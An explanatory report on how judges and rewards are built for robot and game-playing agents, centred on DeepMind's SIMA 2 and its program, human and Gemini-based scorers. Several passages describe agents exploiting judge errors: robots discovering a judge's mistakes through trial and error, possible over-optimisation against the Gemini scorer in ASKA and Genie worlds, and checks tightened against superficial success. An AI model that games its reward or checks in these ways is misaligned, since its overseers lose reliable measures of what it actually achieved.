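How accurate a judge has to be depends on how researchers use it. In the Flamingo study, the team used Flamingo and a purpose-built model to pick successful demonstrations of inserting a large gear, then trained a robot to imitate each model's picks. Flamingo was about four percentage points less accurate, but the resulting robots succeeded at nearly the same rate, 30% against 33%. *RoboReward*, by contrast, found that even small errors can matter when a robot learns by reinforcement. This makes sense because a robot practising for reward can discover the judge's mistakes through trial and error, which a robot imitating selected recordings cannot do.

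Models can also do some of the labelling. Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, label setbacks and recoveries in robot recordings, while people labelled the same recordings without seeing its answers. Across 8,146 recordings, the model's labels for the main type of event matched the people's 88% of the time. People still checked the disagreements. For each new real-robot task, a person took about one minute to label the five flawed recordings.

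### What rewards SIMA 2

SIMA, announced in March 2024, is an agent that follows typed instructions in many video games (Google DeepMind, 2024). The Playhouse seems to have been one of its training environments, since the report on its successor names only one environment that SIMA hadn't used. SIMA could follow hundreds of simple instructions, but it couldn't reply, and its vocabulary was limited to the words in its gameplay recordings.

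SIMA 2, from 2025, is a version of Google's Gemini model that can also control a keyboard and mouse. It first learned from recordings of people playing, some of them made by setters and solvers. According to *SIMA 2*, programs, people and another Gemini model then each had a part in judging it:

| Purpose | Who or what judges |
|---|---|
| Reward for reinforcement learning in the training environments | A program for each task |
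| Reward for learning in new environments | A Gemini model that watches recordings |
| Setting the Gemini model's standards | People who compare pairs of recordings |
| Testing in the Playhouse and other research environments | A program that reads the simulator's data |
| Testing in commercial games | A program that reads the screen, or five human raters per recording |

The first row may be surprising after the Playhouse study, because DeepMind went back to programmed rewards and this time the agent did well. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA and came close to human performance, whether programs or people judged the tasks.

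However, the tasks were very different from the six in the Playhouse. Contractors explored random situations in the games and suggested things to do there. The team also ran its checking programs over all the recordings of human play to find moments when someone had achieved a goal, and turned each into a practice task that started a little earlier. For questions, people wrote both the question and the answer. The agent could therefore practise on a wide range of tasks, as long as someone could write a program to check the result.

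SIMA 2 also started with Gemini's knowledge of language, and its charts of game performance don't include a version trained without reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much the programmed rewards contributed. People didn't judge its attempts in the Playhouse, so there is no direct comparison with the 2022 agents on human requests.

The tests' checking programs had also improved. Some look for a message on the screen, and for suitable tasks the message must now stay there for several seconds. Others fail an agent that keeps acting after it has finished the task. Rules like these would fail an agent that only carried a duck past a bed.

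When SIMA 2 enters an unfamiliar world, no program can check whether it has completed its tasks. One Gemini model suggests tasks, and another scores a recording of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts. The score depends on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The team set these criteria by adjusting the scoring model's instructions until its scores matched people's preferences on a small set of recordings, so human judgement still defines success but millions of marks are no longer needed.

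People made some of these judgements by comparing two whole attempts side by side, which DeepMind had considered impractical in the Playhouse. Such comparisons are practical here because the attempts usually start from the same saved point in the game and have the same single instruction. Scoring whole attempts also makes a necessary step backwards less of a problem, as long as the judge recognises that it was necessary. But one score per attempt doesn't show the agent which of its actions helped.

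The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 hadn't trained on. At first, the agent scored 50 or more on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training, it scored 50 or more on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players.

The Gemini model that gave these scores also supplied the reward, so over-optimisation could explain part of the rise. The same doubt applies to a similar experiment in worlds generated by Genie 3, another Google DeepMind model. After training in city scenes, SIMA 2 improved on most of the test tasks in natural scenes. The scenery was new, but if the same Gemini model scored these tasks, its errors could have raised the scores there too.

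A separate test in ASKA is more convincing because the game's own milestones measured progress, so the agent couldn't have succeeded just by earning high scores from Gemini. After SIMA 2 had practised on tasks that Gemini suggested, people gave it instructions and recorded how far it got in the game. Within an hour it had built a shelter, which neither SIMA nor the original SIMA 2 managed. However, this result comes from a single demonstration.

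SIMA 2 has a short memory and still struggles with goals that take many steps. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, Genie 4 keeps a scene in its generated worlds consistent for up to two minutes. A Playhouse episode is more than twice that long.

SIMA 2 was still the newest agent in the series in August 2026, when Moufarek and Bolton (2026) published *From Atari to EVE Online*. They write that Google DeepMind plans to study agents next in EVE Online, a space game with thousands of players, where a plan can take months to produce results. No rater could watch a recording that long, and Moufarek and Bolton don't explain what the reward will be.
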